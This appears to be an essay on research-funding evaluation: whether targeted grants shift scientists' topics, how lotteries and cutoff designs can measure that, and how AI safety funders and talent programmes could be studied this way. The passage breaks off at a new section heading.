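Myers wanted to know how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic. The NIH runs one-off competitions called requests for applications (RFAs), in which it sets aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as treating opioid abuse. A scientist whose earlier work is far from the topic has to change direction to compete, and will presumably do so only if the money is good enough. Myers estimated the exchange rate between the two:

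1. He measured how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to each RFA.
2. He recorded whether the scientist applied.
3. He estimated how much similarity and money each raised the chance of applying, allowing for how many rivals the scientist could expect.
4. He divided the effect of money by the effect of similarity.

As a made-up example, if an extra $1 million raised the chance of applying by 2 in 10,000 and an extra point of similarity raised it by 1 in 10,000, then $1 million would offset a 2-point drop in similarity.

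In the online appendix, Myers reports that a scientist would need about four times the expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their earlier work. That is a small change of direction. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, the appendix's examples of possible next projects include a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys and a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses, both of which are still virology.

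The only dollar figures predate the published article. The 2018 working paper put the cost of this small change at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that scientists would expect roughly $4 million for a 30% change in their work, more than the NIH pays under any of its common grants. The published article's abstract describes the amount only as substantial, so the fourfold increase is the safer figure.

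Across about 20 million pairings of a scientist with an RFA, the average chance of applying was about 1 in 1,800, and those who applied tended to work close to the topic already. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the closest 1% of scientists had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money on offer mattered much less than closeness to the topic.

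Changing topic may well be easier in AI safety than in biomedicine. Myers points out that single pieces of biomedical lab equipment often cost more than $100,000. A machine-learning researcher can use the same skills and computers for a safety project as for any other. But specialised knowledge and personal taste are obstacles in both fields, and a researcher who leaves a well-paid industry job for a grant may lose more in salary than new lab equipment would cost.

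Myers's exchange rate describes who is willing to apply. To see what a grant changed, he compared winners and losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated constraints on NIH budgets. Winners' later papers were closer to the aims of the call than losers' were, but the difference faded after four to five years.

This is the best evidence that a targeted grant can change its recipient's research direction, because budget constraints have little to do with a scientist's interests. It also shows why the timing of the follow-up matters. A funder who checked after three years would probably see an effect, while one who checked after seven might see none, and both results would be correct. A temporary change may satisfy a funder who wants particular experiments done, but it would not satisfy one who hopes to bring people into the field permanently.

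Making grants larger or longer may do little to change what researchers work on. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked American professors how they would respond to a hypothetical grant whose size and length varied at random. One possible answer was to pursue projects less related to their current work. Realistic changes of 15–30% in a grant's size or length shifted the probability of choosing any given strategy by only 1–2 percentage points. Larger grants made professors slightly more inclined to expand their existing work. The hypothetical grant could fund any project, so the survey provides little evidence about grants tied to a topic, and professors may not act as they say they would. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant matters more for who applies than for how recipients work.

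### Do targeted grants do more than open ones?

Some studies compare recipients of targeted grants with recipients of open grants, for which researchers propose their own topics. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched recipients of the two types from a pool of 10,475 British grantees in physics, engineering and bioscience. They sorted each person's papers into topics using citations between papers, and compared the mix of topics before, during and after the grant. Recipients of targeted grants changed their topics more, but both groups tended to return to their original interests after their grants ended.

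*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a February 2026 paper from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) in London, compares targeted and open grants in Norway and Switzerland. It reports no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than open grants. Changes were gradual and of similar size under both.

The news outlet Science|Business reported that, according to this study, targeted calls don't shift what scientists study in the longer term. That claim is stronger than what RoRI found, because everyone in the comparison had won a grant, so it can't show what they would have done without one. An open grant may also free someone to take up a new subject. If both kinds of grant moved people equally, the comparison would show no difference even though both had an effect. RoRI says that its findings don't suggest targeted funding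 is ineffective, and that programmes with the same label vary widely in their aims and design.

In the study, papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' full publication lists changed less. Scientists credit a grant in the papers that fit it, and may write their other papers much as before. An evaluator who searched only for papers that mention the funder would therefore overstate the change.

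RoRI's project tracks topics more carefully. Its *Targeted funding and changing research landscapes* describes a system that divides research into more than 4,000 topics. In *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, a 2025 conference abstract on what appears to be an earlier stage of the same work, Brady, Traag and colleagues compared how likely each grantee was to publish on a topic before and after the award. To account for changes in science that would have happened anyway, they compared the results with the usual rate of change among people with open grants. AI safety needs such a baseline even more than most fields because, in a growing field, both winning and losing applicants will publish more safety papers.

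If researchers are so hard to move to a new topic, a funder might do better to pay those who already work on it, as the sociologist Jochen Gläser advises. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), a study of biomedical publications, supports this advice because its results suggest that work outside a team's familiar area may have less impact. The advice suits a funder who wants strong papers soon, but it is a poor way to enlarge a field, because the people it would support are the most likely to do the work anyway.

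### Applicants who moved without winning

The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issues calls for specific types of research it wants to strengthen. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) studied winners, rejected applicants and researchers in the same fields who hadn't applied. The foundation supplied data on all applicants to 21 calls between 2011 and 2018, according to their earlier working paper on the study, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023).

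They used topic modelling, which represents a text by the themes its words suggest, to measure how similar each researcher's publications were to the text of the call. For each call, they matched applicants with similar researchers who could have applied but did not. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how much more similar to the call each group's publications became.

Applicants moved further than non-applicants, but winners and rejected applicants moved at a similar rate. Differences in how much people published afterwards did not explain either result. Mancuso and Broström had expected winners to move faster, because a grant gives them the means to do the project and an obligation to the funder. In the working paper, the lack of extra movement among winners was most striking for men and junior researchers.

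Mancuso and Broström attribute this to the effect of applying. They expect this effect to be especially likely with targeted calls, which often require ideas and collaborators that applicants didn't already have. Rejected applicants keep both, and may carry out a smaller version of the project or find other money. Mancuso and Broström point to a similar pattern in a study by Ayoubi and colleagues of 775 applicants to a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary research. Applicants increased their output more than comparable people who had not applied, whether or not they won funding.

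This result seems to conflict with that of Myers, who found that winning made a difference for several years. The Swedish losers may have found funding from other sources more easily than those in Myers's study. Jacob and Lefgren suspected that such funding explained their own small effects, and its availability surely varies by country and topic.

The methods also differ, and Myers's is better suited to isolating the effect of an award. The Swedish foundation may have chosen people who already worked close to the call and had little room to move closer. Suppose winners' similarity scores rose from 70 to 80 and losers' from 40 to 50. Difference-in-differences would estimate an effect of zero. But if the winners, with less room to rise, would have reached only 73 without a grant, the grant added 7 points. Comparing narrow winners with near-miss applicants would largely avoid this problem.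 Finding no significant difference between winners and losers also doesn't prove that none exists.

### When a comparison among applicants shows nothing

If applying moves people and winning adds nothing, a perfectly run lottery will give an effect of zero for a programme that works. Let a be the average change that the call causes in applicants who lose, g the further change from winning, and π the share of applicants who win. The programme's average effect on its applicants is then

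a + π × g

A lottery or cutoff study estimates only g. In the earlier example of a fund with 200 applicants and 40 grants, a was 5 percentage points, g was 10 and π was 0.2, so the programme moved its average applicant by 7 points. If g were zero, as the Swedish result suggests it could be, the programme would still move its average applicant by 5 points, but a lottery study would detect none of that change.

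The error can also go the other way. Suppose that without the call, applicants would have devoted 50% of their papers to safety. Winners stay at 50%, while losers take rejection as a sign that they don't belong in the field and fall to 40%. Winners then do 10 points better than losers, so the grant looks successful. But a is −10, so the programme lowers applicants' average share of safety papers by 8 points (−10 + 0.2 × 10 = −8).

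A funder that found a large application effect and no award effect would still have reason to award grants, because people write proposals in the hope of winning and far fewer would apply if the money disappeared. It might reasonably try smaller grants or invite a wider range of people to apply. It should also find out how unsuccessful applicants managed to continue their work. If other funders paid for it, the application effect depends on that money and would shrink if all the funders cut their budgets together.

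### Were the applicants already turning to the topic?

To measure a, an evaluator needs people who did not apply. Mancuso and Broström compare applicants with matched non-applicants, assuming that both groups would have moved towards the topic at the same rate without the call. But the applicants may already have been turning to it, in which case winners and losers moved together for that reason and neither the call nor the award changed anything. Mancuso and Broström acknowledge that they haven't definitively separated the effect of the scheme from selection.

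Myers's finding that scientists mostly apply when a call is close to their earlier work makes it more plausible that applicants were already moving towards the topic, but doesn't establish it. Such a move may easily not show in their earlier publications. Someone might take up AI safety in January, see a call in June and publish their first safety paper the following spring. Their papers would turn towards safety only after the call, just as they would if the call had caused the change.

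Publication dates offer a partial check, because papers that appear in the first few months after a call were mostly finished before it opened. If applicants' papers are already shifting towards the topic in those months, some of the shift must have started before the call. A fund can also ask applicants which projects they have under way, as long as it makes clear that the answer won't affect their chances. An evaluator could then match applicants with non-applicants who had similar unpublished work.

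Comparing applicants with non-applicants has other weaknesses. A call for proposals may prompt someone to start work on the topic without applying. Counting that person as a non-applicant makes the programme look less effective than it is. It can also be hard to say who was eligible. Mancuso and Broström could look for researchers in the same fields, but a safety fund that accepts engineers and students has no obvious list of everyone who might have applied.

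A draw before the full proposal stage, like the German teaching foundation's, does much more to address the possibility that applicants were already turning towards the subject. Everyone in the draw has shown an interest in it, so those invited and those not are equally likely, on average, to be moving that way anyway. But this comparison can't measure any effect of reading the call and writing the outline, because everyone in the draw has done both.

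### Inviting people at random

To include the effect of hearing about the call, a funder has to randomise before researchers apply. It could list eligible researchers, pick half at random and invite only those to apply. The evaluator then compares everyone invited with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they applied. Applicants' prior interests can't bias this comparison, since chance alone decided who was invited.

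Suppose a fund lists 2,000 people and invites 1,000. Of those invited, 12% apply, and 4% of the others hear about the call and apply anyway. If the programme moves each additional applicant by 7 points, the average difference between the two groups is 0.08 × 7 = 0.56 points. Dividing by 0.08, as in a fuzzy regression discontinuity, recovers the 7 points. The estimate covers people who apply only if invited, who are probably the ones a funder trying to expand the field cares about most.

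The division assumes that an invitation changes someone's work only by getting them to apply. An email from a well-known safety fund might make its reader curious about the subject even if they never write a proposal, and the estimate would then overstate the effect of applying. The undivided difference of 0.56 points doesn't need this assumption, because it measures the effect of the invitations themselves.

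Both figures are valid only if the invitations don't affect the uninvited half of the list. Invited researchers may forward the email to uninvited colleagues, which makes the two halves more alike and hides some of the effect. With a fixed budget, the additional applicants may also win grants that would otherwise have gone to uninvited people, which lowers the comparison group's outcomes and makes the programme look better than it is. Inviting whole departments at random reduces forwarding between the two halves, but not competition for the same grants.

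The more serious difficulty is that a shift of half a percentage point is hard to distinguish from chance, and the shift would be even smaller if few people responded. If the fund invited anyone vaguely eligible and response rates were close to the 1 in 1,800 in Myers's data, it would learn nothing. The design is more practical when the fund can list people who have a reasonable chance of being interested, such as doctoral students in machine learning who have attended a talk on safety.

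### The same work under a new name

Someone who wins a safety grant has a reason to describe their existing research as safety research. They can add an opening paragraph about catastrophic risk to a paper on making image classifiers robust to noise without changing the experiments. An evaluator who judges papers by their abstracts will then mistake the new framing for a change in research direction.

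Relabelling can also look like an application effect. Winners and losers both study the call when preparing their proposals, and both may later use its vocabulary, particularly if the losers are seeking other funders. Both groups' papers would then move towards the text of the call, and further than non-applicants' papers, even if their research stayed the same. This is a third possible explanation of the Swedish results. Sorting papers by citations, as Madsen and Nielsen did, is somewhat harder to distort, because a few fashionable references barely change a list of fifty.

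Even a little relabelling can exaggerate a grant's effect. Suppose winners and losers both devote 40% of their papers to safety, but readers mistake one in ten of the winners' other papers for safety research because of how they are framed. The winners' share would then appear to be 46%, and the grant would appear to have raised it by 6 percentage points.

Ordinary classification errors, which affect both groups equally, make a real effect look smaller. If readers recognise a share s of true safety papers and wrongly include a share f of the others, then

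measured difference = (s − f) × true difference

If a labeling method identifies 80% of safety papers and mislabels 10% of other papers as safety research, a true difference of 10 percentage points between winners and losers appears as 7. An evaluator can estimate both rates by having experts read a sample closely, and then correct the result. The correction fails if the method mislabels winners' non-safety papers more often than losers', so the evaluator should check the errors separately in each group.

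Whoever classifies the papers shouldn't know who received a grant. The evaluator should give them copies without authors' names, affiliations or acknowledgements, which usually name the funder, and mix papers from before and after the decision in random order. The original acknowledgements are still useful for tracing crossover funding. Before anyone starts reading, the evaluator should write down what counts as safety research, with examples of borderline cases. Otherwise the definition may drift towards whatever the grantees are doing.

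Readers who don't know which applicants won funding can still be influenced by a winner's framing, such as an opening paragraph about catastrophic risk. They could first classify each paper from its methods and results alone, then again from the full text. If winners' papers are classified as safety research more often only on the second reading, the winners probably relabelled their work. This method works well for experimental papers but less well for theoretical ones, whose purpose may be clear only from the introduction.

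A language model could classify thousands of papers cheaply, but it may identify a well-known paper and its authors even with the names removed. The evaluator can test for this by asking the model, or a human reader, to guess which papers came from grantees. If the guesses are much better than chance, the text still contains clues about who received a grant.

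## Could AI safety funders' present decisions be studied this way?

Evaluators could probably study some AI safety grants with a cutoff design, but they would need access to the funders' files. None of the six main programmes publishes both its applicants' scores and the cutoff for funding, and some have no fixed cutoff.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched two of the six, the Alignment Project and the smaller Challenge Fund. Coefficient Giving awards much of its technical research funding through open calls. The Long-Term Future Fund relies on donations and makes many small grants to individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money for a few wealthy donors, and the AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

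| Programme | How it judges applications | Line between yes and no | Staff discretion | Applications and awards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project, first round | Five criteria, then expert reviewers and a moderation board; scores not public | Not public | Large: staff help shape shortlisted proposals | Over 800 applied, 101 shortlisted, 60 funded |
| Challenge Fund | Two stages; scores not public | Not public | Large: staff help shape shortlisted proposals | Over 100 applied in the first three months; awards not stated |
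| Coefficient Giving's 2025 technical call | 300-word outline, then a fuller proposal and talks with staff; scores not public | Not public; higher for some topics | Very large | Not stated |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | Numerical ratings by fund managers; not public | A bar that moves with the fund's budget | Large | About 90 applications a month in early 2023 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders value each extra dollar for each applicant | No single line | Large: donors choose whose advice to follow | Number of applicants unclear |
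| AI Safety Fund, latest awards | Not public | Not public | Unclear | Over 100 applied, 11 funded |

### The shortlist at the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the most promising candidate because it sorted many applicants in two steps. It funded about 7.5% of all applicants and 59% of those on the shortlist, based on the figures in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

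Comparing the 60 winners with the 41 finalists who lost would miss part of the programme's effect. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, each shortlisted applicant had four weeks to improve the proposal with a Research Sponsor, an expert assigned by the institute. A mathematician who spent those weeks finding out which alignment problems her methods might solve could easily keep working on them without the grant. The application effect on the losing finalists was therefore unusually large.

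Comparing applicants just above and just below the shortlist line would measure the effect of the sponsor's help along with that of the grant. Suppose that 45% of those who barely made the shortlist won a grant, and that making it raised their later share of safety papers by 6 percentage points. Dividing 6 by 0.45 gives an estimated grant effect of about 13 points, but this attributes the effect of the sponsor's help to the grant. The only safe estimate is the 6-point effect of being shortlisted.

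Luck probably played a fair part in decisions near that line. The timetable allowed one week between the application deadline and the shortlisting results, so if reviewers kept to it, they had little time to make fine distinctions among 800 outlines. An evaluator would also have a good record of applicants' earlier work, since UK AISI asked in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* for up to five relevant outputs and a link to a research profile. But the institute hasn't said whether reviewers scored the outlines on the five criteria or just sorted them into groups. At the final stage, each funder in the coalition could apply its own criteria, so there may never have been a single ranking.

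Many of the winners could easily have worked on something else, so a study could look for a change in the direction of their research. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for instance, are economists who will apply the theory of incentives and information to AI. Another winner, LawZero, is a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio that is developing an AI system meant to be safe by design. Nearly all of its work would presumably be on safety with or without the grant, so an evaluator would have to measure how much work it did.

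The coalition's budget grew during the round from just over £15 million to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. At that average, the original sum would have paid for about 33 projects. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI as saying that its contribution did not change the selection process and paid for more of the projects that had passed it. This would help an evaluator if the panel had already ranked the projects, because outside money would then have determined how far down the list the grants went. However, full applications were due in October 2025 and OpenAI announced its contribution in February 2026, so the coalition may have looked for more money because it had seen strong projects it couldn't afford.

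A second round of grants would have let researchers plan a study in advance. The British government announced the first awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and at that time it expected a second round to open in summer 2026. The UK AI Security Institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

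UK AISI's present funding decisions could follow the pattern of its earlier Systemic Safety Grants. *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes over 300 applications, more than 150 outside reviewers and a shortlist of 82. An expert panel then advised the institute, which chose the final 20. In a programme like this, the chance of reaching the shortlist may jump clearly at a certain reviewer score, while the chance of getting a grant hardly changes there.

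The Challenge Fund is a weaker candidate. It had £5 million, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*, and its grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000, so it could make between 25 and 100 of them. It judged applications as they arrived, so there was no fixed group of applicants with a last winner and a first loser. UK AISI also encouraged people to reapply, in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, before the fund closed in August 2025.

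UK AISI's *Grants* tells applicants to offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Every applicant has a reason to claim this, and the institute can't check the claim unless it tracks what rejected applicants go on to do.

### Judgement at the private funders

Coefficient Giving leaves more to its staff's judgement. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025), published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million over five months for 21 areas of technical research. Applicants sent a 300-word outline, and staff replied within about two weeks. Staff could turn the project down, ask for more information or tell the applicant to revise and resubmit. Small grants often needed only a fuller proposal and a short video call, while larger ones, of up to $5 million, took longer discussions.

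The call also set different standards for different topics. Staff were especially keen on some, such as experiments on models that pretend to share their developers' goals, and had "a high bar" for others, including new designs for more transparent language models. One proposal could therefore be funded and an equally good one rejected because of their topics. A study of how grants affect research direction would have to compare applicants within the same topic, because otherwise the staff's preferences would look like an effect of the grants.

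Some of the funder's grants have no rejected applicants, because its staff also look for founders, suggest projects to researchers and encourage existing grantees to start new lines of work. If a grantmaker persuades someone to found an organisation and then funds it, there is no runner-up to compare it with. Neither a cutoff study nor a lottery could measure the grant's effect, which may be very large.

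Staff shortages might also make such a study possible. A former member of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team recalls plausibly good proposals that the team rejected or left waiting, mostly because nobody had time to assess them. If chance determined whose proposal arrived in a busy month, an evaluator could compare those applicants with people who applied in a quiet one. But busy months often come just before a deadline, and people who apply at the last minute may differ from those who apply early.

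Evaluators of other programmes sometimes compare applicants who got a lenient assessor with those who got a strict one. This works only when assessors get their cases more or less at random. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a manager often receives a series of similar applications, so applicants with different assessors also have different kinds of projects.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method called the S-process, in which recommenders estimate the value of each additional dollar to each applicant and software divides the money accordingly. The donors decide how much weight each recommender gets and can adjust the result. Since an applicant's grant can grow gradually from nothing as the recommenders' opinion improves, there may be no jump in funding for a regression discontinuity design to use. But an evaluator could use the software to rerun a past round without one of the recommenders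 and see whose grants would have changed, which would show how much each applicant's grant depended on who was on the panel.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes how the AI Safety Fund chose its 11 projects only as "a rigorous review process". The proposals answered separate calls on subjects such as biosecurity and the evaluation of AI agents, so any one funding cutoff had only a few winners above it. An evaluator would also first have to find out whether the reviewers' scores were kept when the fund changed managers. The Meridian Institute managed it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it would close.

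### A line that moved with the money

The Long-Term Future Fund comes closest to the textbook case for regression discontinuity, because its managers score applications and compare the scores with a funding threshold. The fund raised the threshold at the end of 2022, when money for the kinds of projects it supports became scarce. It calculated that under the new threshold it would not have made 28% of its grants from earlier that year. By July 2023 it had about $1 million left, roughly what it had been spending each month, and had put on hold about the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that still met the threshold.

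Although the shortage of money had nothing to do with any particular applicant, as in a natural experiment, the fund held back the 40% of grants it rated lowest. Simply comparing the applicants it paid with those it put on hold would therefore bring back selection bias.

Comparing the lowest-rated applicants who were funded with the highest-rated ones on hold would remove most of this bias. The estimate would still largely measure the effect of delay, because the fund expected to make several of the held grants after raising more money. Some applicants also didn't know about the hold, and applicants still waiting for an answer may put off a job search that they would have started at once if rejected.

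Because the bar rose, an evaluator could compare applicants from early 2022 and 2023 whose ratings fell between the old bar and the new one, since only the earlier group would have got grants. Other things also changed, including the number of applications, which rose from 69 a month to 90. The evaluator could correct for some of this by subtracting the change in outcomes among applicants who cleared both bars, as they could get grants throughout. The ratings would also have to mean the same thing in both years, which the fund assumed in its own calculation.

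The fund could have learned much more by drawing lots to decide which of the applicants it rated just above the bar to pay first. It would have spent the same amount and found out how several months without a grant affect someone's plans, though it would sometimes have paid a slightly weaker applicant before a stronger one.

### When another funder steps in

Safety funders overlap so much that a project often continues after one of them rejects it. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all backed both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund also referred two grants worth about $500,000 to other funders, and Coefficient Giving listed other sources of funding in its call for proposals.

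Crossover funding shrinks the difference between winners and near-miss applicants. Suppose each near-miss applicant at one fund applies to two others, with a 40% chance of getting a grant from each. If the decisions are independent, 64% of these applicants would get at least one grant (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) and 36% would get none. A grant that moves its recipient's work by 10 points would then produce a gap of only 3.6 points at the first fund's cutoff.

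For the first fund, 3.6 points is the correct estimate of what its decision changed. But if all three funds reason this way, each could find that its own grants do little and cut them, expecting the others to fund the applicants instead. The applicants would then lose the full 10 points.

In practice, funders who share advisers and opinions will tend to reject the same people, which leaves more near-miss applicants without money and makes the comparison clearer. Those who do find another funder are probably the stronger applicants. Dropping them from the comparison because they got money elsewhere would leave an unusually weak group and exaggerate the effect of a grant.

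Outsiders can have trouble finding out who received money from other funders. In the same 16 months, 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees asked it not to publish reports on their grants, which totaled $1.41 million. An evaluator at another fund might wrongly count some of these people as unfunded. Safety funders could solve this by privately matching their lists of applicants, which would also show how often one funder supports people whom another narrowly rejected.

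### A proposal from the talent programmes

The most detailed plan for a cutoff study in AI safety concerns fellowships and courses. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, proposed it in 2026 alongside her audit of 17 talent programmes. None of the programmes had published a comparison group, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one published its full cost per outcome.

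Thomas-Walters proposes studying decisions that the programmes have already made. The programmes receive far more applications than they can accept, and she says they score applications numerically and keep applicants' contact details, so an evaluator would mainly have to look up what people on both sides of the cutoff did later. Her main outcome is whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and her second is publications. Much of this is visible on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the study wouldn't depend on survey responses.

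Most cohorts are too small to study alone. LASR Labs, for example, takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30, so Thomas-Walters wants to pool data from the programmes. If that isn't possible, she would simply compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out.

Her evidence that applicants near the threshold are alike includes a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, made early on and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. She concludes that selection near the threshold is close to a coin toss, and says this is exactly what the design requires. Selection doesn't have to be that random if the analysis uses fitted lines, but it does for her fallback.

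A fellowship provides training, a mentor and a group of peers, mostly to people trying to enter the field, while a research grant may go to a professor who needs money for one project. The design of a fellowship study could be applied to grants more easily than its results could. A finding that fellowships bring people into safety work would be little help in judging whether grants change what established researchers study.

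### Objections from the programmes

MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, raised several objections. Its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS cannot make them accept anyone else. This is a serious obstacle to randomising admissions, which another participant had suggested for a single round. Thomas-Walters replied that her own design does not require mentors to accept fellows they didn't choose.

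Her reply deals with the practical worry, but the mentors also cause a statistical problem. If each mentor picks from a separate list, there are dozens of small cutoffs instead of one common cutoff. A mentor who studies model internals and one who works on policy may also mean different things by a score of 8. An evaluator could still compare the last person each mentor accepted with the next person on that mentor's list, if the mentors recorded their rankings. Some of these runners-up will have joined MATS under another mentor, just as some rejected grant applicants find another funder.

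MATS also argued that time is short because it expects artificial general intelligence within a few years. It therefore considers any cohort with weaker fellows a real loss, and its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters rightly thinks this favours studying past applicants. For those rejected in early 2025, the 18 months have already passed. The study would take some staff time but wouldn't make any cohort worse. However, rapid changes to the programme limit the value of the findings, which may apply mainly to a version that no longer exists.

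The most interesting objection is that a cutoff study compares the last applicants accepted with the first rejected, so it doesn't measure the effect on the best participants. A member of the team at ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, said that a group of 15 is run mostly for its top three, who may well achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding people are the most likely to have found a safety job anyway, so the programme may make its largest difference to applicants near the cutoff.

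She may be right about their chances of entering the field, but even a small change in those chances could matter a lot. Suppose one person's career in a group of 60 is worth as much as the other 59 together. If the programme raises each of the other 59 participants' chances of working on safety by 10 percentage points, it gains the equivalent of 5.9 ordinary careers. Raising the top person's chance by only 2 points adds another 1.2, and getting that person started a year earlier might add more. A cutoff study would provide no evidence about either effect on the top person.

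How much this matters depends on whether programmes can identify their stars in advance. In ML4Good's experience, people it barely admits never turn out to be among the best. However, in the ratings of 60 junior researchers, the two who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Both pieces of evidence are thin. If stars are as hard to recognise as those ratings suggest, some will be near the admission cutoff, and a large enough study would include them. A lottery among all the strong applicants would include the stars, but it would also struggle to measure the programme's effect on them, because the result could depend on which group got the one exceptional person.

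ML4Good also pointed out that some programmes have no fixed number of places and admit everyone above an absolute bar, whether 15 people pass or 25. A cutoff study can still be done, because the cutoff doesn't have to be arbitrary. Setting the bar in advance also helps, because assessors can't then move it to include a favourite, though those who know where it is can still adjust scores. The ML4Good team member expected the 15th and 16th applicants to be much alike and supported following up people just below the bar.

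Another reply was that admission helps employers, who can treat it as a sign of quality and search less. Thomas-Walters accepted this as a real benefit, but it complicates her outcome measure because part of any difference in employment at 18 months will come from having the fellowship on a CV. If an employer hires a fellow in place of an equally good applicant who narrowly missed admission, the hire counts as a success in the study even though it adds nobody to the field.

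### Surveys and forecasts

Until someone runs such a study, the published evidence consists mostly of participants' own accounts. MATS says that Coefficient Giving has evaluated its work in detail, but those evaluations remain private. In a survey of MATS alumni, 78% of respondents said that their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme. Those words cover a wide range of beliefs, and only 46% of alumni answered. If the 78% is a share of everyone who replied, the share of all alumni who hold this view could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on the views of those who didn't answer.

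In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Another 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters noted that a cutoff study could check claims like these by measuring how long near-miss applicants take to reach their first safety job.

Forecasters try to estimate a grant's effect before anyone makes the grant. *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, predicts whether outsiders will take up the work proposed in 18 AI safety proposals by the end of 2028. It gives three forecasts for each proposal, one each for a donor who gives nothing, part of the amount requested or all of it, and the 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. The forecasts for giving nothing allow for other funders stepping in, so they estimate the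 counterfactual that a donor needs.

The predicted effects of full funding vary widely. It raised the predicted chance of success from 39% to 70% for ControlAI, a campaign group seeking politicians' signatures, but only from 46% to 49% for Timaeus, a research organisation. The median gain was 13 percentage points. When FutureSearch gave three of the proposals to a general-purpose AI agent, the two systems' estimates of the chance of success without a donation differed by 4, 16 and 17 points. They might still have agreed about the gain from a donation, but differences that large are a reason for caution. The outcomes also don't measure research direction, since a team can change its topic completely without any outsider adopting its work.

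FutureSearch says that its system has done well on thousands of other questions. Those results can't show whether it predicts the effects of grants accurately, because a forecaster could be well calibrated about what happens and still be wrong about every effect. If a donor funds a project in full, people can eventually compare the 70% forecast for that case with what happened, but they can never check the 39% forecast for the case in which the donor gave nothing.

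A funding lottery would let a funder test forecasts of how applicants would do with and without a grant. The funder could collect both forecasts for every applicant before the draw, and later compare the predicted difference with the actual difference between winners and losers. If the forecasts proved accurate, the funder would have some reason to trust them for grants it could never put into a draw, such as those to organisations its own staff helped to start.

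## How many applicants would a study need?

A fair draw or a clean cutoff tells us little if too few people apply, because chance differences between winners and losers are larger in small groups. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council had this problem when it checked whether partial randomisation had reduced bias against women, disabled researchers and ethnic minorities. NERC (2025) found slightly less bias than in the council's earlier schemes, but the result depended strongly on the outcome of that particular draw.

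Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Detecting it means getting a statistically significant estimate, one so far from zero that chance would produce it less than 5% of the time if the grant did nothing. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a lottery it takes three steps to work out:

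1. If N people enter the draw and a share P of them win, the gap between the winners' and losers' averages has a standard error of σ / √(N × P × (1 − P)). The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much applicants differ from one another.
2. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all studies would fall short by bad luck.
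3. To give the study an 80% chance, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.80 in total.

Dividing by σ expresses the effect in standard deviations:

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 / √(N × P × (1 − P))

MDRC, an American organisation that evaluates social programmes, uses the same multiplier of 2.8. So does *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that applicants' later safety shares have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

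| Applicants in the draw, half of whom win | Minimum detectable effect, in standard deviations | In percentage points of safety share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.72 | 25 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 14 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 6 |

The smallest detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of applicants, so halving it takes four times as many applicants. The hypothetical fund whose grants shift the safety share by 10 percentage points would need about 380 people in its lottery.

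Few funders can pay for half of a large applicant pool, but following more of the losing applicants costs little and lets a study detect smaller effects. With 40 grants, the minimum detectable effect is 0.63 standard deviations if the evaluator follows 40 losers and 0.50 if the evaluator follows 160. Following even more losers cannot bring it below 2.80/√40, or 0.44, because the winners' average remains uncertain. Detecting an effect of 0.4 therefore takes at least 49 grants, and detecting an effect of 0.2 takes at least 196.

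### Counting people instead of papers

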